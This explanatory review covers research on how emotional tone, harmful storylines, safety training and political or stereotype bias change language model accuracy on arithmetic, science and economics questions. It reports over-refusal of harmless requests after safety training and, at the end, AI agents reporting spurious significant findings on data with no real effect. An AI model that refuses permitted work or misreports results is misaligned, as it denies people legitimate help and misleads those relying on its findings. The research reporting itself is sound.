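A second language model caught at least one error that human checkers missed. In the original problem, Maddison has 5 boxes with 50 marbles in each and gets 20 more marbles from a friend. In a mournful rewrite, her boxes are empty, but the human checkers judged the two versions mathematically equivalent. The rewrite didn't go into the test.

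Dokme and colleagues tested 18 models. Twelve were smaller models that anyone can download, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The other six, which they call frontier models, were DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and o3. These are the average percentages correct when the prompt did not ask for step-by-step reasoning:

| | Original | Neutral paraphrase | Emotional | Neutralised |
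|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller models, GSM8K | 78.6 | 77.3 | 73.5 | 77.4 |
| Smaller models, MultiArith | 86.6 | 86.9 | 83.7 | 87.8 |
| Smaller models, ARC | 82.5 | 81.3 | 76.3 | 81.3 |
| Frontier models, GSM8K | 96.5 | 96.6 | 94.2 | 95.0 |
| Frontier models, MultiArith | 98.6 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 98.4 |
| Frontier models, ARC | 96.3 | 96.9 | 94.2 | 95.9 |

Dokme and colleagues put the loss from emotional wording at 2 to 10 points, depending on the model and the problems. Individual results varied more widely. Llama 3.2 3B lost 11 points on MultiArith, while GPT-5.4 lost 0.3 points on the science questions. Mistral 7B did 1.5 points better on the emotional versions of MultiArith. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped a little, reducing the smaller models' average loss on GSM8K from 5.1 points to 4.2.

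Some emotions lowered accuracy much more than others. Across all 18 models, the average drop was 6.4 points for disgust, 5.2 for fear, 4.1 for sadness, 2.6 for anger, 2.4 for surprise and 1.9 for joy. The drop for disgust was largest on the science questions, at 9.8 points.

### Emotion or rewriting?

To make the neutral paraphrases, Dokme and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 pad each problem with bland filler until it was about as long as the emotional versions. Accuracy on these paraphrases differed from accuracy on the originals by only about one point on average, and in no consistent direction.

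Some individual results suggest that much of the drop comes from rewording itself rather than emotion. The four largest of the downloadable models averaged 94.7 percent on the original GSM8K problems, 92.4 percent on the neutral paraphrases and 91.8 percent on the emotional versions. Their scores therefore fell 2.3 points with neutral rewording and 2.9 points with emotional rewording. On MultiArith, the frontier models' scores fell as much with the neutral paraphrases as with the emotional versions.

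The paraphrases also change less of the text. They mostly insert words such as "exactly" and "steadily" into the original sentences, whereas the emotional versions often restructure the sentences. The neutralised versions are a fairer comparison because they keep much of the restructured text but remove the emotion. On GSM8K, neutralising recovered 3.9 of the 5.1 points that the smaller models had lost, so most of their loss seems to depend on the tone.

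Even this comparison has a flaw, because neutralising a problem can make it easier than the original. Mistral 7B solved 52.0 percent of the original MultiArith problems, 53.5 percent of the emotional versions and 61.3 percent of the neutralised ones. Removing the emotion seemed to help the model a great deal, even though adding it had not lowered the score.

Dokme and colleagues also report that neutralising the wording fixed 70 percent of the problems that a model had solved in the original version but not in the emotional one. This figure overstates the benefit of neutralising, because it counts only problems the model got wrong in the emotional version, and any rewording would have fixed some of those.

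Length doesn't explain the results either. In 17 percent of one set of 1,675 failures, the emotional version was no longer than the original.

In tests of three other styles on two small models, Shakespearean and bureaucratic wording did no harm, although the Shakespearean text was as hard for a language model to predict as the emotional text. The third style, flat descriptions of decay and grime with no emotion words, lowered scores by about 3.5 points, roughly as much as emotional wording did on average. For these models, the harm may come from vivid, unpleasant detail rather than from the feelings of the person asking. That would also explain why disgust did the most harm.

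Stronger emotional wording seems to hurt performance more. On rewrites that passed the checks, four small models lost an average of 2.8 points at the rewriting model's mildest setting and 17.5 points at a much stronger one. But 39 percent of rewrites at the stronger setting failed the checks, so many of those that passed may have changed the meaning in subtler ways.

### How the models go wrong

In one GSM8K problem, Elvis drives west from his house for 5 hours and then east for 8 hours, always at 18 miles per hour, and the solver has to work out how far he is from home. He goes 90 miles west and then 144 miles east, so he ends up 54 miles east of his house. The small model Qwen 2.5 3B answered the original, neutralised and paraphrased versions correctly.

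In the disgusted version, Elvis drives for "a disgusting 5 hours" and then has to "slobber his way back east for another revolting 8 hours". The model answered 234 miles, which is the total distance Elvis drove (13 hours at 18 miles per hour) rather than his distance from home.

Dokme and colleagues used another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to sort 1,866 failures on emotional versions by type. They did the same for failures on the other versions:

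| Type of failure | Original | Neutral paraphrase | Neutralised | Emotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading a condition | 37.7% | 50.3% | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Distraction from what matters | 4.5% | 13.8% | 16.5% | 30.0% |
| Stopping too early | 6.7% | 13.8% | 13.2% | 8.6% |
| Other | 51.0% | 22.1% | 16.0% | 12.4% |

Models misread conditions about as often with neutral rewording as with emotional rewording, for example by forgetting the savings that someone started with or misunderstanding "each". They stopped early more often with neutral rewording, so neither failure seems to be specific to emotion.

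Distraction, which Dokme and colleagues call attention competition, was the only kind of failure that was more common in the emotional versions. For example, a model might calculate a one-way trip when the question asks about a round trip. Distraction accounted for 40 percent of failures on disgusted versions. This resembles the suggestion that a frightening subject draws people's attention away from an argument's structure. However, Claude probably had access to the emotional language when it classified the failures, which might have made it more likely to label them as distraction.

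Emotional wording also changes a model's internal activity. Dokme and colleagues measured how far different versions of a problem shifted last-layer activity from that for the original in four small models. The emotional versions shifted it three to four times as far as the neutralised ones, measured by cosine distance (1 minus the cosine). Disgust and fear caused the largest shifts and also reduced accuracy the most.

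But a larger shift in activity doesn't reliably predict more mistakes. Joy moved the activity slightly further than sadness did (0.21 compared with 0.19) but harmed accuracy less than half as much. A simple classifier could identify the emotional versions from the models' activity almost perfectly, so the activity reflects the tone in some form. That doesn't show that the tone interferes with the models' arithmetic.

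### The strongest models

Frontier models lost much less than the smaller ones, and on GSM8K most of what they lost did not come back when the emotion was gone:

| Model | Original | Emotional | Neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.8% | 94.1% | 94.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.8% | 90.9% | 93.3% |
| GPT-4o | 98.0% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5 | 96.5% | 94.9% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 95.8% | 95.8% |
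| o3 | 97.0% | 94.4% | 95.7% |
| Average | 96.5% | 94.2% | 95.0% |

GPT-5.4 did equally well on the emotional and neutralised versions. As a group, the six models recovered 0.8 of the 2.3 points they had lost when the emotion was removed, and half of that recovery came from GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of them. Some trace of the emotion may survive neutralising, but more likely the rest of the loss remains because the emotional rewrite slightly changed some of the problems. The neutraliser never saw the originals, so it couldn't undo those changes.

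An example from Dokme and colleagues shows how this can happen. In the original problem, 5 schools each have 7 rows of 8 children, which makes 280 children. The fearful version has 7 rows "divided among 5 different Schools". Llama 3.1 8B multiplied 7 by 8, which Dokme and colleagues count as a skipped step. But if there are only 7 rows in total, 56 is the right answer.

In another example, a company takes three groups of 200 employees on a tour, with 7 guides for each group, so 621 people go. In the fearful version, the guides watch from the shadows, and the question is how many people are "trapped" on the tour. A careful reader might not count the guides. The neutralised version asks how many people were on the tour, which removes the ambiguity as well as the emotion. Dokme and colleagues audited 2,400 of their GSM8K rewrites and found only three errors, all borderline, but an audit for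 altered mathematics could easily miss ambiguities like these.

They kept the most altered version of each problem, which may have made this worse, because it favours heavier rewriting and any change of meaning that the checks missed. This probably didn't matter much on GSM8K, because the versions they chose between all differed from the original by very similar amounts, and rewrites taken directly from DeepSeek-V3 lowered accuracy by 2.8 points, compared with 3.0 to 3.5 for the trained model's rewrites. But on the science questions, DeepSeek's rewrites had no effect, which Dokme and colleagues think is because they weren't emotional enough.

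The frontier models' other results are better evidence that tone matters. Neutralising the wording recovered 1.7 of the 2.1 points they had lost on the science questions, and 0.9 of the 1.1 they had lost on MultiArith. On average, GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and o3 scored higher on the neutralised versions than on the emotional ones by 0.5 points on GSM8K, 0.8 on MultiArith and 1.0 on the science questions. Emotional tone therefore probably lowers the scores of models this strong by about a point or less. An effect that small is hard to distinguish from chance in a single model. DeepSeek-V3's loss on GSM8K, for example, has a margin of error of about 1.5 points.

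### Adding a sentence instead

Zhao and colleagues added a short emotional sentence to each question instead of rewriting it. The sentences were five to eight words long, such as "I feel like crying over this mess." They tested three models on six sets of questions, covering arithmetic, medicine, reading comprehension, general reasoning, common sense and social situations. Accuracy hardly changed on arithmetic and medicine. It varied most on social situations, where the same emotion could raise one model's accuracy and lower another's.

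Stronger wording made little difference. On the medical questions, "I am extremely afraid" did barely more harm than "I am afraid". Sentences written by people had about the same effect as those written by GPT-4o. Zhao and colleagues also trained a small program to choose an emotion for each question, and it did at least as well as the average fixed emotion on all five question sets they tried.

These findings seem to conflict with the results from *TEMPER*, but Zhao and colleagues also rewrote the GSM8K questions themselves. Averaged over the six emotions, their results were:

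| Model | Original | Emotional sentence in front | Rewritten question |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.1% |
| GPT-OSS | 94.7% | 93.7% | 90.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 95.0% | 94.9% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3 | 93.9% | 93.9% | 90.5% |

Rewriting lowered these models' accuracy by three to four points, somewhat more than the frontier models lost in the other study. The two studies differ less on the size of the effect than on its cause. Zhao and colleagues attribute the loss to paraphrasing, but they had no unemotional paraphrases for comparison. Some of their rewrites may also have been faulty. Their surprise rewrites lowered accuracy by about 7 points, compared with 2.5 in Dokme and colleagues' test on GSM8K.

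An added emotional sentence might do less harm than rewriting the problem, because a model can ignore the sentence and still have the original problem. Rewriting mixes the emotion with the quantities, as in "a disgusting 5 hours", so the model has to separate them.

### Pleas and threats

The best-known claim about emotional prompts was that they improve performance. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, added pleas such as "This is very important to my career" to the end of prompts. They reported relative improvements of 8 percent on one set of tasks and 115 percent on a harder one.

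The average gains from adding an emotional plea were small. On the easier set, six models averaged 51.65 without a plea and 51.98 with one, and GPT-4's score fell from 80.75 to 78.96. On the harder set, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is expert performance, the average rose from 10.16 to 10.61. Relative improvements can look enormous when the starting score is close to zero. Llama 2's score rose 2,500 percent, from 0.06 to 1.56, but was still barely better than guessing.

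Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) point out in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* that the large figures came from choosing the most successful pleas. They tested the method on six models with 750 hand-checked problems and found an improvement of about 1 percent, which was not statistically significant.

In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues tested the same plea, along with threats and offers of money, on five models using difficult science and engineering questions. They found no meaningful overall effect. One prompt sharply lowered two Gemini models' scores because it was written as an email, and they responded to the email instead of answering the question.

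Accuracy on individual questions rose by as much as 36 points and fell by as much as 35, but these changes may be due to chance. Meincke and colleagues asked each question 25 times per prompt. If a model gets a question right half the time, a gap of 36 points or more between two prompts will arise by chance in about one of every 60 comparisons, and they made thousands of comparisons.

Threats can affect accuracy more when a model has to answer immediately. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) asked four models 570 multiple-choice questions and told them to reply with only a letter. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, got 82.4 percent right with no added text and 71.2 percent after threats such as "I will destroy you". Flattery hurt another small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, more than threats did, lowering its accuracy from 70.9 to 60.5 percent. The larger Gemini 2.5 Flash scored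 slightly higher after threats.

A second study, *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026), asked the same models to show their reasoning. GPT-5 nano's accuracy now stayed between 86.2 and 87.0 percent whatever the tone, and was slightly higher after a threat than after a neutral introduction. The threats were also worded differently, so the reasoning may not fully explain the result. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst after a rude introduction (87.7 percent, compared with 90.1 for the neutral one), but that introduction also told it to answer immediately and add no extra text. Its answers were shorter, so it may have been following that instruction rather than reacting to the rudeness.

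### Newer models and harder questions

Luo, Lu and Salam tested eight models that accept speech, including Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (October 2026). They rewrote 353 tasks, including graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics, in the words of an impatient user and had a computer-generated voice read them calmly. The change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 3.9 points to a gain of 2.6. Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 0.6 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 1.0.

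The models often detected the frustration in the wording. When Luo and colleagues asked whether the speaker sounded frustrated, the models answered yes for 40 to 75 percent of the versions with frustrated wording, even though the voice was calm and the models had been told to ignore the words.

Luo and colleagues started with 400 tasks and discarded 47, nearly 12 percent, because rewriting them in a frustrated tone had removed information. One rewrite, for example, referred to options "A through J as given" without listing them.

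The test covered only mild frustration. The closest emotion in Dokme and colleagues' study was anger, which was one of the less harmful ones. With 353 tasks, the test also couldn't reliably detect a loss of one or two points, which is about what their results suggest for models this capable.

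## Does harmful subject matter, or the training against it, lower accuracy?

Models can solve most arithmetic problems about crime and violence, but nobody seems to have checked properly whether they do better on the same problems without the harmful content. Safety training can greatly reduce accuracy on ordinary problems, although newer methods avoid most of the loss.

### Arithmetic about crime and violence

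Basu and colleagues built ToxicGSM, a set of arithmetic problems with harmful storylines, from about 4,000 GSM8K problems that take two or three steps to solve. A model without safety training rewrote the problems. A second model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, then picked out the well-formed rewrites and tried to solve them. The researchers kept the roughly 1,920 that it solved correctly, and students checked those by hand.

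Five other models solved between 78 and 87 percent of the problems, and Basu and colleagues saw little loss of accuracy. But their selection method would tend to hide a loss, because a harmful story that confuses models in general will often confuse the selecting model too, and the problems that model fails are left out of the test. Suppose 200 of 2,000 rewrites are confusing, and the selecting model fails on 150 of those and no others. Only 50 confusing problems remain among 1,850, so a 10 percent loss would be measured as less than 3 percent.

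The study also has no baseline, because it doesn't report the models' scores on the original versions of the same problems. It gives three of the models' scores on ordinary GSM8K problems, but that test used different prompts and wasn't restricted to short problems. LlamaMath 8B scored 81.5 percent on the ordinary problems and 84.9 percent on the harmful ones, while Qwen2-Math scored 80.4 and 78.2 percent. DeepSeekMath scored 32.5 and 86.9 percent, and harmful stories can't plausibly have improved its arithmetic by 54 points. The gap more likely arose because the ordinary test began with eight worked examples, which some of these models handle badly. When Basu and colleagues put just two worked examples before each harmful problem, DeepSeekMath's accuracy fell to 60.9 percent and Qwen2-Math's to 4.1 percent.

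Even with a proper baseline, the cause of any drop in accuracy would be somewhat uncertain, because the harmful versions have a more varied vocabulary and more deeply nested sentences than GSM8K problems usually do.

The choice of models matters too, because four of the five are mathematics specialists. Two of those, the LlamaMath models, are Llama models that had only been pretrained before their developers trained them on mathematics. They may never have had safety training, so they are a poor test of whether learned caution interferes with arithmetic. The only general-purpose model, Qwen3 4B, had the lowest score (77.7 percent), although Basu and colleagues describe its mathematical ability as quite strong. Some of its failures could be refusals, which the study doesn't count separately from wrong answers.

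### Asking for a safe answer

Basu and colleagues also tried telling the models not to produce harmful content and, if a request was unsafe, to "answer using a safe alternative". In a separate test they steered the models towards safer answers by changing their internal activity. The accuracies on the harmful problems were:

| Model | No intervention | Safety instruction | Safety steering |
|---|---|---|---|
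| LlamaMath 8B | 84.9% | 86.4% | 88.0% |
| LlamaMath 70B | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 86.9% | 87.8% | 87.9% |
| Qwen2-Math 7B | 78.2% | 70.9% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 77.7% | 49.0% | 77.7% |

Qwen3's accuracy fell by almost 29 points with the instruction. The instruction doesn't require the model to solve the problem as written, so a model that makes up a harmless problem and solves that one follows the instruction but is marked wrong. The drop therefore may not mean that caution interferes with arithmetic.

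The gain for LlamaMath 70B is also hard to interpret. Without any intervention, it surprisingly did no better than the much smaller 8B version. The instruction and two kinds of steering each raised its accuracy to between 91 and 92 percent. Perhaps something about the plain prompt, such as the lack of any instruction, had been lowering its accuracy.

To steer a model, Basu and colleagues recorded its activity on harmful questions paired with harmful answers, and on the same questions paired with safe answers. They found the main direction in which the two sets of activity differed, then added a small amount of it at every layer while the model solved the arithmetic problems. Adding a second direction, which separated correct solutions from wrong ones, raised accuracy further in all five models, to between 79.6 and 92.3 percent.

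Safety steering raised LlamaMath 8B's accuracy by 3.1 points on the harmful problems but barely changed it on ordinary GSM8K problems (from 81.5 to 81.7 percent). The harmful content may therefore have lowered the model's accuracy by a few points, but the evidence is weak because the two tests used different prompts and Basu and colleagues chose the steering strength by trying several and comparing the results. Steering for safety also doesn't reliably help. An earlier method they tested for comparison cut DeepSeekMath's accuracy to 50.5 percent and Qwen3's to 32.4 percent.

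Basu and colleagues looked for an explanation using integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each word in a question contributes to the answer. In LlamaMath 8B, the numbers contributed more after steering. Where steering corrected the answer, the harmful words and the text around them contributed less. They suggest that steering reduces the load on the models' internal safety mechanisms, so the models can focus on the mathematics. But LlamaMath may not have such mechanisms. Distraction, which Dokme and colleagues found to be more common with emotional wording, is a simpler explanation.

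Distracting words may lower accuracy even when they aren't harmful. In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added one word to the end of each question and made seven models reply with a single token (a word or part of one). A random word such as "banana" often lowered accuracy about as much as an obscenity did. When the models could answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not statistically significant.

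### The safety tax

Researchers use the term "safety tax" for the reasoning ability that a model loses through safety training. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured it in s1.1-32B, a model that other researchers had trained to reason at length. They trained it further on 1,000 harmful requests, each paired with a safe response. In one version of this training, every response consisted of a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal. In the other, the responses contained long reasoning. They then tested the model on competition mathematics (AIME 2024), graduate-level science (GPQA) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH500):

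| | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful requests answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on short refusals | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on long safe responses | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

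Training on short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers but halved the model's average accuracy, to below its level before it learned to reason at length. Training on long responses lowered accuracy by only 7 points but prevented far fewer harmful answers. Two other reasoning models also lost about 15 points on GPQA after training on the short refusals.

Training on 1,000 examples with the same few lines of reasoning might make a model reason less about everything, so the loss may have little to do with safety. To check this, Huang and colleagues would have needed to train another copy of the model on equally short, repetitive replies about harmless subjects.

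Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested a related idea, that accuracy drops because the model is trained on text unlike its own. They had the model rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training on them. In a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on four sets of ordinary problems fell from 57.8 to 18.5 percent with the original short refusals, but only to 48.7 percent with the rewritten ones. The model's average score on three safety tests was 99.5 percent with the original examples and 96.3 percent with the rewritten ones. In the 32-billion-parameter version, accuracy on a slightly different set of tests fell from 68.4 to 47.0 percent with the original examples and to 60.1 percent with the rewritten ones.

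How researchers update the model also affects its accuracy. When Xie and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters on the rewritten examples, the smaller model scored 59.2 percent on the ordinary problems, slightly more than before safety training, and 98.7 percent on the safety tests. They also raised its safety score from 38.3 to 89.3 percent by training it on just ten of the original short refusals. Much of the accuracy lost by training on 1,000 examples may therefore be avoidable.

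Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, instead remove the part of each safety update that conflicts with reasoning. Each step of training changes the model's parameters in some direction. Write s for the change that would make the model safer and r for the change that would improve its ordinary reasoning. If s · r is negative, the safety change works against reasoning, so they replace s with

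s′ = s − (s · r / |r|²) r.

For example, if s = (3, −2) and r = (0, 1), then s · r = −2 and s′ = (3, 0). The safety update to the first parameter is unchanged, but the second parameter no longer moves in the direction that harms reasoning. This removes the conflict only to a first approximation, so large steps could still harm reasoning somewhat.

With this method, average accuracy on five tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge went from 65.5 to 64.8 percent in a 7-billion-parameter model and from 73.4 to 73.8 percent in a 14-billion-parameter one. Sun and colleagues also mixed ordinary problems into the training, and both this and the correction to the updates helped preserve accuracy. Leaving out either one lowered the smaller model's accuracy on MATH500 from 93.1 to 90.6 percent. Even a standard reinforcement learning method with neither measure lowered that model's average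 accuracy by less than 4 points, so a loss as large as the one Huang and colleagues found is not inevitable.

### A loss on ordinary problems

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines this kind of tax as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. A large tax means the training damaged the model's reasoning in general. It doesn't show that the model has particular trouble with charged subjects, because none of the reasoning tests Huang, Xie and Sun used was designed to include them. A model could lose 30 points on competition mathematics and also lose 30 points when the same problems are set in a story about fraud.

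A small loss of accuracy on general tests doesn't rule out a large change in how a model handles charged subjects. The 7-billion-parameter model that lost less than a point in Sun and colleagues' general tests also refused 47.7 percent of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, up from 4.7 percent before safety training. Adding examples of such requests to the training reduced this to 22.3 percent. These figures count refusals rather than wrong answers, so they don't measure accuracy.

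Over-refusal also depends on how developers train a model. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) compared 26 models on survey questions about subjects like gender roles and religious trust. Only GPT-5 both answered the sensitive questions accurately and refused few of them, and it refused them slightly less often than benign ones.

### Harmless comments on touchy subjects

A topic can also distort a model's judgement about whether a text is harmful. Websites use language models to detect abusive comments, and the models sometimes flag harmless ones. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that offensive words explain only part of this. GPT-4o was more likely to flag a harmless comment if it contained an offensive word, but roughly half of the harmless comments it flagged contained none. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the comment "Yes you are." to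 be toxic.

To test the effect of topic, Wang and colleagues took 5,000 harmless comments and introduced each as part of a discussion about a particular subject. The comments themselves stayed the same. Compared with a neutral introduction, the share that each model wrongly flagged changed by this many percentage points:

| Topic of the introduction | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
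| Politics | +0.26 | +0.90 | +0.60 |
| Workplace | +0.14 | +0.36 | −0.54 |
| Democrats | 0.00 | +0.38 | +0.18 |
| Republicans | +0.16 | +1.16 | +1.06 |

The effects are small. The largest, for Republicans in GPT-3.5, is 58 extra mistakes in 5,000 comments. Some of these mistakes may be reasonable, because context is evidence about what a comment means. For example, "Can you read?" is more likely to be an insult in a political argument than at an eye test. Every comment in the test was harmless, so the results can't show whether a political topic made the models worse at telling abuse from harmless comments or just more likely to label any comment abusive.

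More recent examples suggest that excessive suspicion is only part of the problem. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) describes models that flagged a comment for casually using the word "toxic" about fan culture, but passed hostile texts that lacked the usual threatening words. A model that was merely too suspicious would flag more harmless and hostile texts alike. Making both kinds of error suggests that a model relies too heavily on individual words, although a few examples can't show how common this is.

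### Has anyone tested both at once?

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, came closest to comparing models with and without safety training on charged and neutral versions of the same problems. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B on the same 60,000 general examples. One copy then received 20,000 English safety examples, and the other received another 20,000 general examples. Both copies answered harmless questions that sound sensitive, and GPT-5-mini judged which answers were more helpful.

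In English, the judge preferred the copy without safety training in 57.9 percent of comparisons. In four other languages the average was 41.6 percent, perhaps because the English safety examples had less effect in those languages. The judge's preferences seem fairly reliable, since in a separate check the judge and a human reader chose the same answer at least 88 percent of the time when neither called a tie.

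This design isolates the effect of the safety examples much better than comparing finished models would. Yoon and colleagues chose questions that sound sensitive because, they point out, ordinary tests rarely trigger a model's safety mechanisms. But they measured helpfulness, and a correct answer can be less helpful because it is vague or leaves out practical detail. They also didn't pair the questions with neutral versions, so the copy without safety training might have been more helpful on any subject.

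A fairly simple experiment would give both copies the ToxicGSM problems and the GSM8K originals, and count refusals separately from wrong answers. No published study appears to have made this comparison, with these problems or any others.

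## Do political and social beliefs distort answers that can be checked?

Political and social beliefs can distort answers that can be checked. Several models from 2024 solved logic puzzles more often when the answer fitted a gender stereotype. Most models in a 2026 test did better on economic questions when the published answer favoured government intervention, although a few of the newest showed almost no lean. There is less evidence that models argue towards a preferred conclusion, unless researchers give them a political identity or train the preference into them.

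### Puzzles that fit or contradict a stereotype

Alice and Ben travel to work on different trains, one on the metro and one on a commuter train. One of them is a doctor and the other is a nurse. There are two clues:

1. Alice takes the metro.
2. The nurse takes the commuter train.

Alice isn't on the commuter train, so she isn't the nurse. She must be the doctor, which makes Ben the nurse. If the second clue had been about the doctor, the same steps would have made Alice the nurse. Calling the two people Person A and Person B removes any hint of gender without changing the logic.

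Jahara, Dredze and Levy (2025), in *Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles*, generated 2,016 puzzles of this kind, a collection they call PRIME. Each has a single solution and comes in three versions with the same logical structure: one fits a gender stereotype, one contradicts it and one is neutral. The stereotypes cover 21 subjects, including jobs, food, toys and household chores. On the smallest puzzles, which are the size of the one above, the models solved these shares:

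| Model | Fits stereotype | Neutral | Contradicts stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 67.3% | 56.0% | 41.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.5% | 51.4% | 40.1% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 55.8% | 40.5% | 33.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.6% | 48.6% | 38.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.8% | 35.7% | 23.2% |

A puzzle this small has four possible solutions, so guessing succeeds 25 percent of the time. Llama 3.1 8B did no better than guessing when the answer contradicted a stereotype.

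Most of the extra mistakes were about the stereotyped item. Qwen gave people the wrong job, food or toy in 16 percent of the puzzles that fitted a stereotype and 46 percent of those that contradicted one. Its error rate for neutral items, such as trains, rose less, from 22 to 30 percent.

Stereotypes seem to affect which puzzles a model solves more than how many it solves. Averaged over the five models, accuracy was 45.6 percent on the two gendered versions combined and 46.4 percent on the neutral version. A model would produce this pattern if it followed the clues as far as it could and then relied on the stereotype. The belief bias that Poddar and colleagues found in neutral syllogisms may work in a similar way.

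Writing out the reasoning helped here too. In the main test, models were told to return only the finished grid, but when Llama 3.1 70B could reason step by step, it solved 71 percent of the puzzles that fitted a stereotype and 68 percent of those that contradicted one. The models solved almost none of the largest puzzles, which had four people and three things to work out about each, so those puzzles can't show an effect on accuracy.

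Jahara and colleagues also asked two of the models, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, directly about stereotypes, for example whether a man or a woman was eating the steak. The models declined to choose in 76 to 96 percent of cases, which is sensible, since such questions have no answer. They had probably been trained not to express the stereotypes, but the stereotypes still influenced how they solved the puzzles.

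Few people would find a puzzle about steak and salad upsetting, so PRIME tests social expectations more than emotional charge.

### Cause and effect in economics

People who favour free markets tend to expect a higher minimum wage to reduce employment, while people who favour government intervention tend to expect employment to hold up. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested whether models answer questions that divide these groups more accurately when the evidence supports one side than the other.

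They started with 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals. Each finding has a cause, an outcome, a description of the setting and the direction of the effect (increase, decrease, no significant effect or mixed). The direction comes from the original study's estimates. A model gets everything except the direction, which it has to predict.

Lee and colleagues identified contested findings by asking four models what each side would expect, without telling them the measured direction. They counted a finding as contested if the models' majority answers for the two sides differed, which gave 1,056 contested findings. Two economics professors reviewed 126 of the classifications, and one accepted 94 percent of them and the other 98 percent. This check is fairly weak because the professors saw each classification and only had to say whether it was valid. The models also saw each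 paper's title, which may sometimes have revealed the result.

Of the contested findings, 507 came out as supporters of intervention would expect and 371 as supporters of free markets would. The other 178 matched neither expectation. Here are the results for seven of the 20 models:

| Model | Accuracy when the finding fits intervention | Accuracy when it fits free markets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 75.5% | 55.3% |
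| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.5% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.4% | 64.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 77.1% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.6% | 69.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 71.7% |

Seventeen of the 20 models did better on findings that fit a pro-intervention view, by an average of 10.5 points across all 20. The gap was still 9.5 points when Lee and colleagues compared findings on the same topics that GPT-5-mini had rated equally difficult. It was 20 points in healthcare but only 1 point in trade.

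The mistakes leaned the same way, with wrong answers in 15 of the 20 models matching the interventionist expectation more often than the free-market one. This count understates the lean, because a model can make a free-market mistake only on a finding that fits the interventionist expectation, and there were more of those. With 352 findings of each kind, 18 of the 20 models leaned towards intervention.

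Some of the lean could come from sensible guessing. Of the findings that matched one side, about 58 percent fit intervention and the rest fit free markets. A model that knew 40 percent of the answers and guessed the rest, choosing the interventionist answer 58 percent of the time, would be right on 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.58 = 75 percent of the findings that fit intervention and 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.42 = 65 percent of those that fit free markets. It would show a gap of about 10 points without any political preference. But even a model that guessed every answer in this proportion would show a gap of only 16 points, so such guessing doesn't fully explain the 20-point gap for Qwen 3 8B.

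Contested findings were also harder overall. The 13 proprietary models averaged 60.8 percent on them and 74.5 percent on the rest. The two sets of findings aren't matched pairs, and politics may not be the reason for the difference. The averages imply that the proprietary models were right on only about 21 percent of the 178 findings that matched neither side, so surprising results account for much of the difficulty.

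### Are published findings a fair standard?

Lee and colleagues chose leading journals because those journals review studies rigorously. But they acknowledge that the published record may still be skewed, since researchers choose which questions to study and journals choose which results to print. If published research leans towards intervention, a model that learned this lean from the literature would get credit for it.

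Researchers' politics may also affect what they find. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) describes a project in which 42 teams analysed the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Teams who favoured immigration tended to find that it increases support, and teams who opposed it tended to find the reverse. Their estimates of the change in support for each one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population differed by an average of 2.8 percentage points. But the evidence is mixed. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) cites similar earlier studies in which researchers' prior beliefs were not strongly associated with their results.

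Using AI to analyse data could make published findings less reliable. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four leading AI agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported statistically significant results between 54 and 98 percent of the time, compared with the 5 percent expected from honest testing of one hypothesis.

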